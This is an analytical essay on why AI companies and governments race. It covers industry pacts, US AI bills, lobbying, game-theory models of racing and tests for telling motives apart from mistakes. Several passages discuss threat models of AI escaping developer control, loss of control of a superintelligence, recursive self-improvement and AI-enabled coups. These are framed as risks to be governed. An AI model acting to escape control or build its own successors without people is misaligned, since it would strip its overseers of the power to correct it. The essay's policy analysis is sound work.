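The industry's first collective response was a one-page pact, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September. It calls for four layers of checks, including independent oversight by boards and evaluators from outside the companies. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as an instruction to press ahead, project optimism and "police yourselves". Trump called the accord "morally binding". Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks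 treated the matter as settled.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. The Next Web reports that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised shared alerts about serious incidents and, "where appropriate", outside testing. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

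Neither agreement could get companies out of a prisoner's dilemma. The accord covers most of the main American rivals but doesn't stop any of them from racing. The Paris Call leaves out two of those companies and both leading countries. A company would lose little by signing either agreement, whether it wanted real limits or hoped to avoid them, so its signature is poor evidence of its motives. Outside testing could still make a stricter agreement easier to enforce later.

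OpenAI's Pachocki made a more specific proposal in November. Each company would adopt "common limits" on its models and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI reached a particular milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's loss curve in return, but warned that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could presumably respect a limit on loss alone and still make its models much more capable.

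The form of a limit affects who gains from it. If a leader has a capability score of 90 and a laggard has 70, a common limit of 100 makes the leader wait when it gets there, and the laggard can catch up. If a rule instead lets each company improve by ten points a year, the laggard stays 20 points behind. Pachocki proposed a common limit, which would hold the leader back more, unless the leader also reached the safety milestone first. On this point the critics' charge doesn't fit what OpenAI proposed.

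### What the bills in Congress would do

At the start of December 2026, Congress had three major AI proposals before it. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*).

| Proposal | Who would test the models | Main requirement | Limits on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revised FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Independent organisations | Evaluations, but no binding federal safety standards | None |
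| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Independent organisations | Government approval before release | None |
| SAFE AI Act (Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties | The regulator could set them |

Only the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would give the signatories of the July statement what they seemed to want. It would let the regulator limit how fast capabilities grow or the resources that go into frontier models, and require meaningful human oversight. In effect, the regulator could ban fully automated AI research. Whether this would protect the leading companies depends on how the regulator used its power, because it could slow all companies equally or hold back only the most advanced. Most of the measures would not take effect for 18 months,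 so companies could keep racing until then.

Who would be exempt also matters for the consolidating reading. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, would have varied its requirements by developer size. One of its sponsors, Scott Franklin, said it focused "only on the handful of companies" at the frontier, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Such rules place the heaviest burden on the leaders and spare the start-ups Liu worried about. A company that wanted to keep out newcomers would do better with rules that applied to everyone.

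The bills' treatment of state laws changed quickly. In June, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, drafted a bill that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). None of the December proposals would override stronger state laws. All AI companies, leaders and laggards alike, might welcome a single set of weak national rules. Such rules would be efficient among the companies but would leave the public worse off, so whether an institution counts as efficient depends on whom we include among the actors.

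The SAFE AI Act has some features of a new deal. Sara Jacobs's office presented the plan as bipartisan on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and Maloy is a Republican. Supporters of regulation had been losing to the White House and its industry allies, and they could win by splitting off Republicans whose voters are worried about AI. Another Republican, Nathaniel Moran, has argued that the party should answer those worries with safeguards that still let America move fast. But Maloy is so far the only Republican behind any of the three proposals, and Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, so Republicans have not split much yet.

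### What the companies lobbied and paid for

Anthropic's private lobbying is harder to reconcile with its appeal. On 16 October Politico published a draft bill the company had been showing lawmakers. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the bill's terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also have overridden some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

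Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thinks it might have made dangerous models harder to stop than they already were. That is a serious problem for the efficient reading, because a company in a prisoner's dilemma wants a limit strong enough to bind its rivals, and the draft would have restrained the regulator as much as the developers.

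Anthropic's quarrel with the administration may also explain why it wrote a weak bill. In June the Commerce Department had forced the company to withdraw its two best models over a weakness that Anthropic considered minor. If Anthropic described that weakness accurately, the department could not have met the draft bill's standard for blocking a model. The company could sincerely want a limit on the whole industry while also playing a second game, with the government, in which it wanted protection from officials who might single it out.

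A spokesperson said the draft reflected proposals Anthropic had been promoting since June, so it may also have been out of date by the time it leaked. In November Amodei set out five principles for legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors without people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him as saying that federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling", and that complying with it should not protect companies from lawsuits. This position is much closer to the SAFE AI Act than to the October draft. Amodei may have changed his mind as AI research accelerated, or adjusted to the criticism and to a Congress already moving in that direction.

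Alex Bores, a New York legislator, said in September that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying their lobbyists to do the opposite. Campaign money for the 2026 midterm elections partly supports his claim. Leading the Future, a fund that prefers light national rules to a patchwork of state laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and it chose Bores as its first target. But Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

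Anthropic therefore funded the side it supported in public, months before Amodei's appeal and the leak of its draft bill. Brockman's support for Leading the Future is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's September appeal, although he acted for himself and a year earlier. He and Altman have since called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Hashim and colleagues expect AI money in the 2028 elections to far exceed what donors spent on the midterms, so both men will have a chance to fund candidates who would write such standards into law.

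## The view that reckless moves are mistakes

The explanations so far assume that the people making moves in the AI race broadly know what they are doing. If they don't, some of these moves may be mistakes that no gain in another arena makes up for.

A large enough catastrophe would wipe out an actor's winnings in every arena. A president who loses control of a superintelligence doesn't keep the votes that racing brought in, and a company doesn't keep its share price. Suppose an actor's holdings across all arenas are worth 14, and racing would add 2 but carries a probability *p* of losing everything. Racing is worthwhile only if 16 × (1 − *p*) exceeds 14, which requires *p* to be below 12.5%. If the actor starts with 38, *p* has to be below 5%. On this reasoning, an actor who is doing well elsewhere has more reason to be careful in the race. But *p* includes only the risk that the actor's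 own move adds, which may be small if a rival is racing anyway.

### Why actors may not correct their mistakes

Tsebelis sets mistakes aside because he expects actors to correct them. He also sets aside habit and jealousy, because he assumes that people act to achieve their goals.

It is reasonable to expect actors to correct their mistakes when they make a choice often and can easily change it. A company that charges too much for a product will see its sales fall and can cut the price next week. But a state may decide only once whether to deploy a superintelligence, and if it loses control, it can't try again. Even a mistake that actors notice quickly may be hard to fix. When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman, they learned within days that they had misjudged the staff, and most of them had to give up their seats to reverse the decision.

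Feedback can also be too weak to correct anyone. Suppose that each new model a company releases has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the company thinks the chance is 0.1%. It releases 20 models and nothing goes wrong. That outcome had an 82% chance if the true risk is 1%, and a 98% chance if it is 0.1%. Someone who began by thinking the two figures equally likely should still give the higher one a 45% chance. It would take about 300 safe releases to make the 1% figure look implausible, and if that figure is correct, the company would probably have had a disaster by then. Meanwhile, each safe release makes the company's managers more confident in their judgement.

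Tsebelis could reply that his theory covers only actors with adequate information, so it does not apply to cases like this. That reply protects the theory but limits its use, because we would first need to show that the actor behind a race move knew enough to choose well, and in the AI race this is often disputed.

### The argument that a race defeats its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts the premises of people who want the United States to race, and argues that they make racing a bad idea. The premises are that the first state to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with their own survival.

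If so, a nuclear-armed rival would see an American project as a threat to its existence. It might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. It could also try to steal the research, which would end the American lead if it succeeded. Making theft impossible would give the rival more reason to attack. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger, each with a problem. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then they wouldn't be racing. The United States might keep its project secret, but it would probably be too big to hide. Or rivals might think they could win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

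Their second danger is loss of control. A lead is decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, because otherwise rivals will catch up. But very fast improvement leaves the least time to work out how to control the AI.

The third danger is a domestic coup. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country, which would make a coup much easier. A president who raced to win an election might end up in a country where elections no longer decided who governed.

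A state has to get past all three dangers to win. With an 80% chance of getting past each, its overall chance would be only 51%. This argument comes close to implying that advocates of racing hold contradictory beliefs, which would make them irrational by Tsebelis's own definition.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of R = 10, T = 2, P = 1 and S = 0. A state with these payoffs should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will too. They add that their analysis holds even if states only mildly prefer mutual restraint. A mild preference would still make it an assurance game, but it would change how states are likely to behave. If R, the payoff from mutual restraint, were 2.1, a state would need to be more than 91% sure that its rival would hold back.

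They also give an example in which a state races despite knowing the risk. The United States is about to build a superintelligence and thinks there is a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. The example treats these outcomes as equally bad, so the United States goes ahead. It would stop if inspections could cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%. It would also stop if it expected China to keep control and thought extinction more than twice as bad as domination.

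In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reach a similar conclusion through a different argument. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = 0, then revise the payoffs.

They lower P to 1 because they think advocates underestimate the dangers of a race. Making AI do what its developers intend would remove only one of the five dangers they list. It wouldn't stop someone from misusing an obedient AI, a rival from starting a preventive war, or people from gradually handing power to machines. Laws and treaties could reduce these dangers but take time. A race also disrupts technical safety research. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study and use each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

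They lower T to 3 because the winner may not dominate anyone. A state with far better AI might be able to overpower its rivals, but one only slightly ahead could not. Rivals may also close the gap by stealing a model. AI companies' security is generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale, and only level five can withstand a determined attack by a powerful state.

The payoffs are now T = 3, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. This is true only of strict dominance, because racing is still as good as holding back if the rival holds back, and better if the rival races. A state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should therefore still race. If T were 2.5, a state that was more than two-thirds sure that its rival would hold back should do the same. Their argument therefore depends on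 the cooperation they go on to recommend. Sanctions would lower T, and joint work on safety would raise R. They are less sure about deterrence, in which states threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced projects, because it could lead to war.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think no rival is certain to race, and that a state makes its rival more likely to race if it races too.

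### Misjudged rivals and the missile gap

The United States badly misjudged a rival in the late 1950s. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957, American intelligence agencies predicted that it could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged their fears by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. But in September 1961, using satellite photographs, the agencies cut their estimate of Soviet launchers to between 10 and 25. The true number seems to have been four, fewer than the United States had.

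The agencies had large budgets, expert staff and strong reasons to get the answer right, yet they needed about four years and a new technology, the spy satellite, to do it. By then the United States had expanded its missile programmes because of the mistaken estimate, and even after correcting it, the country went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Khrushchev probably sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to make up for the American lead.

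Ignorance is only part of the explanation, however. The Air Force, which stood to gain most from a missile build-up, gave the highest estimates of Soviet strength, and the Army and Navy gave lower ones. Kennedy had an election to win. In February 1961, after he had won it, his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap, but Kennedy still asked Congress for more missiles the next month. An officer who mistakenly believed the high estimates would have asked for the same missiles as one who was playing a nested game, using estimates he doubted to win funding. The false belief may have lasted as long as it did because it was useful in fights over budgets and votes.

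Governments could make the same mistake about AI more easily. As *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* points out, AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and tests of what it can do are often inaccurate. Each side might believe it would win a confrontation, and one might not know that the other had already broken into its computer systems.

The assurance game from the earlier funding example, with T = 3, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, shows how such an error could lead officials to choose the worse option. Suppose a rival is 80% likely to hold back, but officials put the chance at 30%. By their estimate, racing is worth 1.6 and holding back 1.2, so they race. At the true odds, racing is worth 2.6 and holding back 3.2. Tsebelis expects actors to notice their mistakes, but if the rival starts racing in response, the officials will take that as evidence that they were right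 all along.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn of such a self-fulfilling prophecy. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, which found that neither China's public statements nor the available evidence on its investments showed that the country was racing to AGI.

### People and language models in a laboratory race

Mistakes are easier to identify in a laboratory, where the experimenters set the payoffs. In the experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, pairs of people recruited online took the role of rival companies in the race game described earlier. Each had to pass a comprehension test first. The prize for winning was worth £2. The main analysis covers 2,888 decisions by 338 people.

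The maximum risk that a winner would lose everything was 10%, 60% or 90%. The table shows the average payoffs for two players who stick to one move, alongside what people chose from the second round on.

| Maximum risk | Each player's payoff if both always play Safe | Each player's payoff if both always play Unsafe | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 55.8% |
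| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 56.4% |

Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% risk than at 60%, but there was no significant difference. Their evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population, predicts that Unsafe play falls from 98% at 60% risk to 2% at 90%, according to *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026).

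Much of the Unsafe play at 90% risk was probably a mistake. Only a player who wins or ties can lose everything, so coming second can earn a player more. Against an opponent who always plays Unsafe, a player who does the same will tie and earn 6.8 on average. A player who chooses Safe once and Unsafe from then on will finish half a step behind, take no risk and earn 16.6. But some Unsafe moves were sensible even at 90%. Against an opponent who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move in a nine-round race wins the prize with only a 10% risk of losing it.

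The study's title, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, refers to a pattern the researchers found after their planned tests had failed. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third. The evidence is thin, because the result was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) in one version of the full analysis and not significant (*p* = 0.113) in the other, which left out each player's first move. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, being further behind was weakly associated with lower odds of choosing Unsafe again.

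There is better evidence that people copied each other. If the opponent had just played Unsafe, the odds that a player would do the same rose by about 80% (*p* = 0.002). People's appetite for risk in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they played.

Trying to catch up isn't necessarily a mistake, since only the winner gets the prize. It is a mistake when the danger of winning outweighs the prize, as it did for many players at 90% risk. The experiment therefore supports the idea that rivalry can make people less sensitive to danger, but not the stronger claim that players who fall behind are irrational.

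In August 2026 Pham and colleagues repeated the experiment with seven language models, each of which played 60 sets of moves. Over the first five rounds, the rate of Unsafe choices was 17% for GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5 and 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, which was close to the human rate of 56%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

The effect of falling behind depended on the model and its instructions. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when the prompt described the company's executive as willing to take large risks, it chose Unsafe 50% of the time when last and 63% when leading or tied.

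Pham and colleagues also tested whether a small, older model, Qwen2.5-7B, understood the game. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but got only 17% of the expected-payoff calculations right. It could still produce moves that looked like a strategy. Language models are poor evidence of how executives think, but the result is a warning against assuming that a leader whose decisions form a plausible pattern must have calculated the payoffs.

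### Habits carried from one game to another

Real leaders play many games at once, which may itself cause mistakes. In *Behavioral Spillovers and Cognitive Load in Multiple Games* (Bednar, Chen and colleagues, 2010), people played two different games at the same time, each against a different opponent. How people played one game, and how well they did in it, depended on what the other game was.

The researchers used entropy to measure how varied the results of each game were. In a game with four possible outcomes, entropy is zero if every pair of players reaches the same outcome, and 2 bits, its maximum, if all four are equally common. The version published in 2012, *Behavioral spillovers and cognitive load in multiple games*, reports that strategies common in low-entropy games spread to high-entropy games, but not the other way round. People seem to have learned a habit in games where the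 right move was fairly obvious and then used it in games where it wasn't.

Each player faced different opponents in the two games, so changing moves in one game gained the player nothing in the other. Players who wanted to earn as much as possible should have treated the games separately. Their behaviour in one game depended on the other, as in a nested game, but it is better described as failing to optimise in each game than as optimising across both.

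Reusing an old habit may be sensible once the effort of thinking is counted. If a separate strategy would earn someone 1 more but take effort worth 1.5 to work out, the habit is the better choice. This defense is plausible when little is at stake, but weaker when a decision could cost billions of dollars or kill many people, although presidents and chief executives have to divide their attention among more than two games.

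Habits could easily affect AI development. A founder who got rich by releasing software early and fixing it later may treat a dangerous model the same way. An observer might think the need to please investors had changed the payoffs of the race, when experience with investors had only shaped the founder's habits.

### Errors of fact and disagreements about the odds

The players in the race experiment had no voters, investors or staff, so it can't show whether leaders take risks for the sake of other arenas. It does show that people will take bad risks even when no other arena is involved. The players were also strangers competing for a couple of pounds, while governments and companies have expert advisers and months to think. The missile gap suggests that these advantages help less than we might hope.

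It is also hard to call leaders ignorant of the danger when they publicly warn that AI could be catastrophic, but they could still be wrong about what a rival intends, how large a lead is, or whether their own restraint would make a difference. In Katzke and Futerman's account, advocates of racing know the risks but fail to see what follows from their own beliefs.

An observer who dislikes a decision can always call it a mistake, so this explanation is as easy to abuse as the outside weight *w*. To support it, we need evidence of what the actor believed at the time and of facts available then that contradicted that belief.

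The number of Soviet launchers was a fact of this kind, which a good enough photograph could settle. The chance that a superintelligence will escape control can't be observed this way, and Katzke and Futerman deliberately don't estimate it. Suppose that in their example, with a 20% chance that China will build a superintelligence, one American official puts the risk of losing control of an American one at 10% and another puts it at 30%. The first will want to build one and the second won't, even if they have read the same reports and want the same things, and nobody can point to an error by either of them.

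Even the result would be only weak evidence about which official was right. Suppose the United States built a superintelligence and kept control, an outcome to which the first official had given a 90% chance and the second 70%. Someone who had found them equally credible beforehand should then think it only 56% likely that the first was right.

Some disagreements do show that somebody is wrong. If Washington and Beijing each think they have a 70% chance of winning the race, at least one of them is overconfident, though it may be impossible to say which.

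Honest disagreement is also more dangerous when several developers can act alone, because the most optimistic one will tend to go first. That developer may have been just as careful as the ones that held back.

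## How to tell the explanations apart

### Explaining a move after the fact

The main objection to the theory of nested games is that an analyst can make any odd choice look rational by adding an arena afterwards. The analyst can explain an early model release by saying that investors wanted progress, and a late one by saying that customers wanted reliability. If an analyst checks ten arenas that had nothing to do with a decision, and each has an independent 5% chance of seeming to fit by luck, the chance that at least one will seem to fit is about 40%.

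Political scientists debated a broader version of this objection in the 1990s. Green and Shapiro, in *Pathologies of rational choice theory* (1994), argued that research explaining politics through rational choice had produced few well-tested results, and that researchers rescued failed theories after the fact. A researcher who assumes only that people pursue their goals consistently can respond to any failed prediction by assuming they had different goals, better information or a different attitude to risk. Johnson (1996), in *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*, quotes their complaint that it isn't obvious "what sorts of behaviors, in principle, could fail to be explained" this way. Green and Shapiro wanted researchers to name beforehand a credible alternative explanation and the results that would favour it.

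In *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?* (1999), Walt complained that scholars of war and security rarely tested their formal models. He counted 89 articles with such models in four journals between 1989 and 1998, and only 35 of them contained systematic evidence. The rest relied on deduction and anecdotes.

Walt also criticised some existing tests, including Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman's study of the 1898 Fashoda crisis, in which France backed down in a confrontation with Britain. Their model implied that France would back down only if it preferred backing down to war. But their only independent evidence of French preferences was the foreign minister's remark that war was better than national dishonour. Walt accepts that the minister was probably bluffing, but an analyst who infers France's preferences from its retreat can't then use those preferences to explain the retreat. Similarly, an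 analyst who infers from an early release that a company cared a great deal about its investors can't then use that concern to explain the release.

The model had eight possible outcomes, but most of the statistical tests asked only whether one particular outcome had occurred. In one test, 442 cases looked like successes because the model had correctly predicted that acquiescence would not occur, even if it had predicted the wrong alternative. A study that asked only whether an AI company had raced would have a similar weakness. A good explanation should also predict which safeguard the company will weaken, and when.

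### What the defenders replied

Green and Shapiro's book provoked so many responses that a journal devoted a double issue to them, which was republished as *The Rational Choice Controversy* (1996). The political scientist Susanne Lohmann replied in 1995 that formal models are useful even if nobody tests them, because they expose faulty reasoning. She thought Green and Shapiro had mistaken several kinds of collective problem for prisoner's dilemmas, and so had treated findings that supported the theory as refutations of it.

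An analyst could easily make that mistake about AI. Two developers might interact only once and both hold back. This would count against the theory if they were in a prisoner's dilemma, but not if they were in an assurance game. Calling it an assurance game is a valid defence only if there was already evidence that each developer preferred mutual restraint to racing alone. An analyst who switches to that game after seeing the result is doing what Green and Shapiro objected to.

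Johnson admits that rational choice theorists test their work too little, but he rejects the charge of theorising after the fact. He argues that a model has no implications for the real world until someone specifies the actors' goals, information and attitudes to risk. If its predictions then fail, researchers can reasonably conclude that they misdescribed the situation, and revise the description while still assuming that people are rational. He also says that we can judge a theory only against its rivals, and that Green and Shapiro offered none.

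This defends rational choice as a research programme better than it defends any particular explanation. Researchers may revise a model to fit a case, but they can't then use that case to confirm the model. If an analyst uses an early release to estimate how much a company cares about funding, the only way to test the estimate is to see whether it predicts the company's other decisions. Johnson's demand for rival theories is easier to meet here, because the race itself or a mistake could also explain an apparently reckless move.

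### When a nested-game explanation can fail

The funding example shows how such a test would work. In it, a developer with a restrained rival races if its weighted outside reward exceeds 1. Suppose it races when the outside reward is 2, which any weight *w* above 0.5 would explain. If it later holds back when the reward is 0.8, *w* must also be below 1.25. Together, these decisions imply that it will race for a reward of 3 and hold back for 0.5. If it races for 0.5, no single value of *w* fits all its decisions, and the explanation fails unless something else has changed.

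To test a nested-games explanation, the analyst has to name the other arena and measure its payoffs without using the move itself as evidence. Contracts, opinion polls and forecasts written before the decision can help. Tsebelis's French study used the first round of voting to measure these payoffs. A rise in a company's value after a release is less useful, because the company may not have expected it.

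The move must also change when the outside arena changes and the race doesn't. If a developer cut its testing because it needed money, it should test for longer once it has secured several years' funding. But funding and rivalry often change together, since a powerful new model attracts investors and alarms competitors. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using dates that don't depend on the state of the race. For example, the law fixes the dates of American federal elections, and listed companies usually announce the dates of their results weeks in advance.

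Finally, we would expect developers in the same position in the race to behave differently if their situations outside it differ. If two have equally good models and the same view of the danger, but only one needs money this year, we would expect that one to cut more corners. As with Tsebelis's parties, comparing each developer with its own past behaviour is more reliable. Suppose developer A reduces its testing from 30 days to 20 as a funding round approaches, while developer B, which isn't raising money, goes from 25 days to 22. Whatever affected both probably explains three of the ten days A cut, and the funding round might explain the other seven.

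### What each explanation predicts

| Point of disagreement | Gain in another arena | Best response within the race | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Were outside payoffs measurable beforehand? | Yes, and they were large enough to change the best move | Perhaps, but the actor would have made the same move without them | Perhaps, but they were too small to justify the move |
| Do moves follow rivals or outside events? | Outside events, even when the race hasn't changed | Rivals' advances, changes in the lead and new evidence of danger | False beliefs or old habits, and the moves stop if the actor learns better |
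| Did the actor know the risk? | Yes, and accepted it for a gain elsewhere | Yes, and thought restraint would be worse given what the rival would do | No, or failed to see what followed from it |

A large outside payoff doesn't show that a company moved to get it, because the company might have made the same move anyway. But if nobody could have foreseen a gain in votes or funding, that gain can't be why the actor moved.

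Timing is the best way to tell outside motives from rivalry, but it may not distinguish rivalry from error. A government that speeds up after a false report of a rival's breakthrough is still responding to what it believes about the race. To identify the mistake, researchers would need to know what evidence the government had and whether it slowed down once it learned the truth.

Researchers can separate mistakes from the other two explanations by asking whether the company knew the risk. But a company that cuts its tests to meet a deadline may release a model without knowing how dangerous it is. The release might then look like a mistake, although the company chose not to find out, perhaps because of its investors or its rivals. So researchers also need to ask why it cut the tests.

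### Do releases follow rivals or outside events?

There seems to be no systematic study of whether AI companies bring releases forward after a rival's launch, or before a funding round or an election. The closest is GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies released 11% of these later in the EU than in the United States, or not at all in the EU. The equivalent figure for the UK was 7%. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, especially data protection law.

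This comparison largely holds the race constant, because the same company is releasing the same model against the same rivals. The EU and the UK also had similar data protection laws, but EU regulators enforced theirs more aggressively, and delays were more common in the EU. The comparison is therefore good evidence that an outside arena can affect when companies release models.

But the regulators slowed companies down, so the study doesn't explain why anyone hurries. The regulators also had little effect on access to the best models. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time. The EU waited 71 days for the web version of one such model, Claude 3 Opus, but software developers there could use it as soon as Americans could.

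Researchers already have much of the data to study rivals' launches. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) gives dates for 47 models from eight developers. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) lists 29 releases by leading developers and finds that shares with more exposure to AI outperformed those with less in the days around those releases. So investors do react to releases, but that doesn't show that developers choose their release dates to please investors.

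Any study of rivals would have to allow for coincidence, because releases are so frequent. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) puts the typical gap between a leading developer's advances on benchmarks at about 2.6 to 4.8 months. Suppose a company has four rivals, each of which releases a major model every 15 weeks. Even if none of the companies react to each other, there is a 44% chance that at least one rival will have released a model in the two weeks before any given date. In a sample of 60 releases, about 26 would come within two weeks after a rival's by chance, and a count as high as 33 wouldn't be surprising. Journalists can therefore find many examples of companies apparently responding to each other, even if the timing is coincidental.

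Holidays may also affect release dates. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that Chinese developers now bunch their releases around the Lunar New Year, when people spend more time online, and that each expects the others to do the same. Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu all released models around the 2026 holiday. But so did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which had less reason to care about it, and a handful of examples from one year could easily be a coincidence. The holiday fell on 29 January in 2025 and 17 February in 2026. If it affects release dates, the releases should move with it from year to year.

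Releases could also come in bursts without any pressure from rivals or outside events. *Real Option AI* (2025) models a company that waits until a release is worth making, then publishes either a small update or a major new system. It predicts that companies will disclose less about performance and safety just before a major release and much more when it comes out. Green and Shapiro wanted researchers to specify alternative explanations like this one beforehand. Showing only that releases come in bursts wouldn't rule it out.

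### Testing times and late safety reports

A release date alone doesn't show that a company cut safety. The time testers had is a better measure, but few companies report it consistently. For *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the blogger miclchen used an AI model to compile developers' and testers' disclosures, and checked some of the results.

METR had seven days with GPT-4.5 in early 2025 but spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 that summer. The UK's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and only three working days with Opus 4.6 the following February. All four periods are shorter than the 20 business days that the EU's code of practice describes as appropriate for most evaluations of systemic risk. The periods don't decline steadily, and miclchen warns that the models with published figures may not be representative.

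Opus 4.6 also shows why a single case is hard to interpret. Anthropic released it during a busy period for its rivals, in the same month as its $30 billion funding round and two weeks before the Lunar New Year. An analyst could blame the short testing time on any of these, or on poor planning.

Safety reports sometimes arrive late as well. Fortune (2025) describes how Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual report, and how OpenAI published one for its Deep Research model weeks after launch. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) covers 1,493 results that developers reported from evaluating their own models' social impacts, of which 87% appeared at release and 13% later. The later reports tended to be more thorough, so a delay doesn't always indicate carelessness. Nobody seems to have checked whether reports come later when competition is more intense.

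Better reporting would make the explanations easier to tell apart. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reports on chemical and biological risks, would have developers state how much time their teams had to consider test results before release. Researchers could then see whether that time shrinks after a rival's launch or before a funding round, and whether the people making the decision had a realistic chance to understand the risk.

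### Does it matter who owns the company?

Shareholders, private investors and non-profit bodies want different things from a company, so another way to test the theory is to compare companies with different types of owner. Researchers have scored AI companies on safety, but they don't appear to have compared the scores in this way. Two sets of scores allow a rough comparison.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) asked seven experts to grade nine companies, on a scale where an A is worth 4 and a C is worth 2. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues checked whether 16 companies had published evidence of keeping promises they made in 2023 and 2024. The averages below group the companies by who controlled them at the time.

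| Type of developer | Average safety grade, 2026 | Average score on White House promises, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-profit or trust has a controlling role (OpenAI, Anthropic) | 2.47 | 82% |
| Listed, or part of a listed company | 1.27 (four companies) | About 53% (ten companies) |
| Other private companies | 0.48 (three companies) | About 40% (four companies) |

The large gap between these groups may partly reflect their different positions in the race, not just the effect of a public mission. OpenAI and Anthropic are leading developers, while the listed group in the second comparison includes Adobe and Salesforce, which mostly do other things. Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, averaged 74.4%, compared with 40.7% for everyone else. Among members, the gap between the two mission-controlled companies and the four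 listed ones is about 11 percentage points, or roughly three of the 30 items scored. Google was only one item behind Anthropic.

Another problem with the safety grades is that the experts graded company structure, among other things, so a higher overall grade partly reflects the ownership whose effect we are trying to measure. In risk assessment, which covers how companies test their models, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all received a C+. That comparison shows no sign that having a listed parent made Google less careful.

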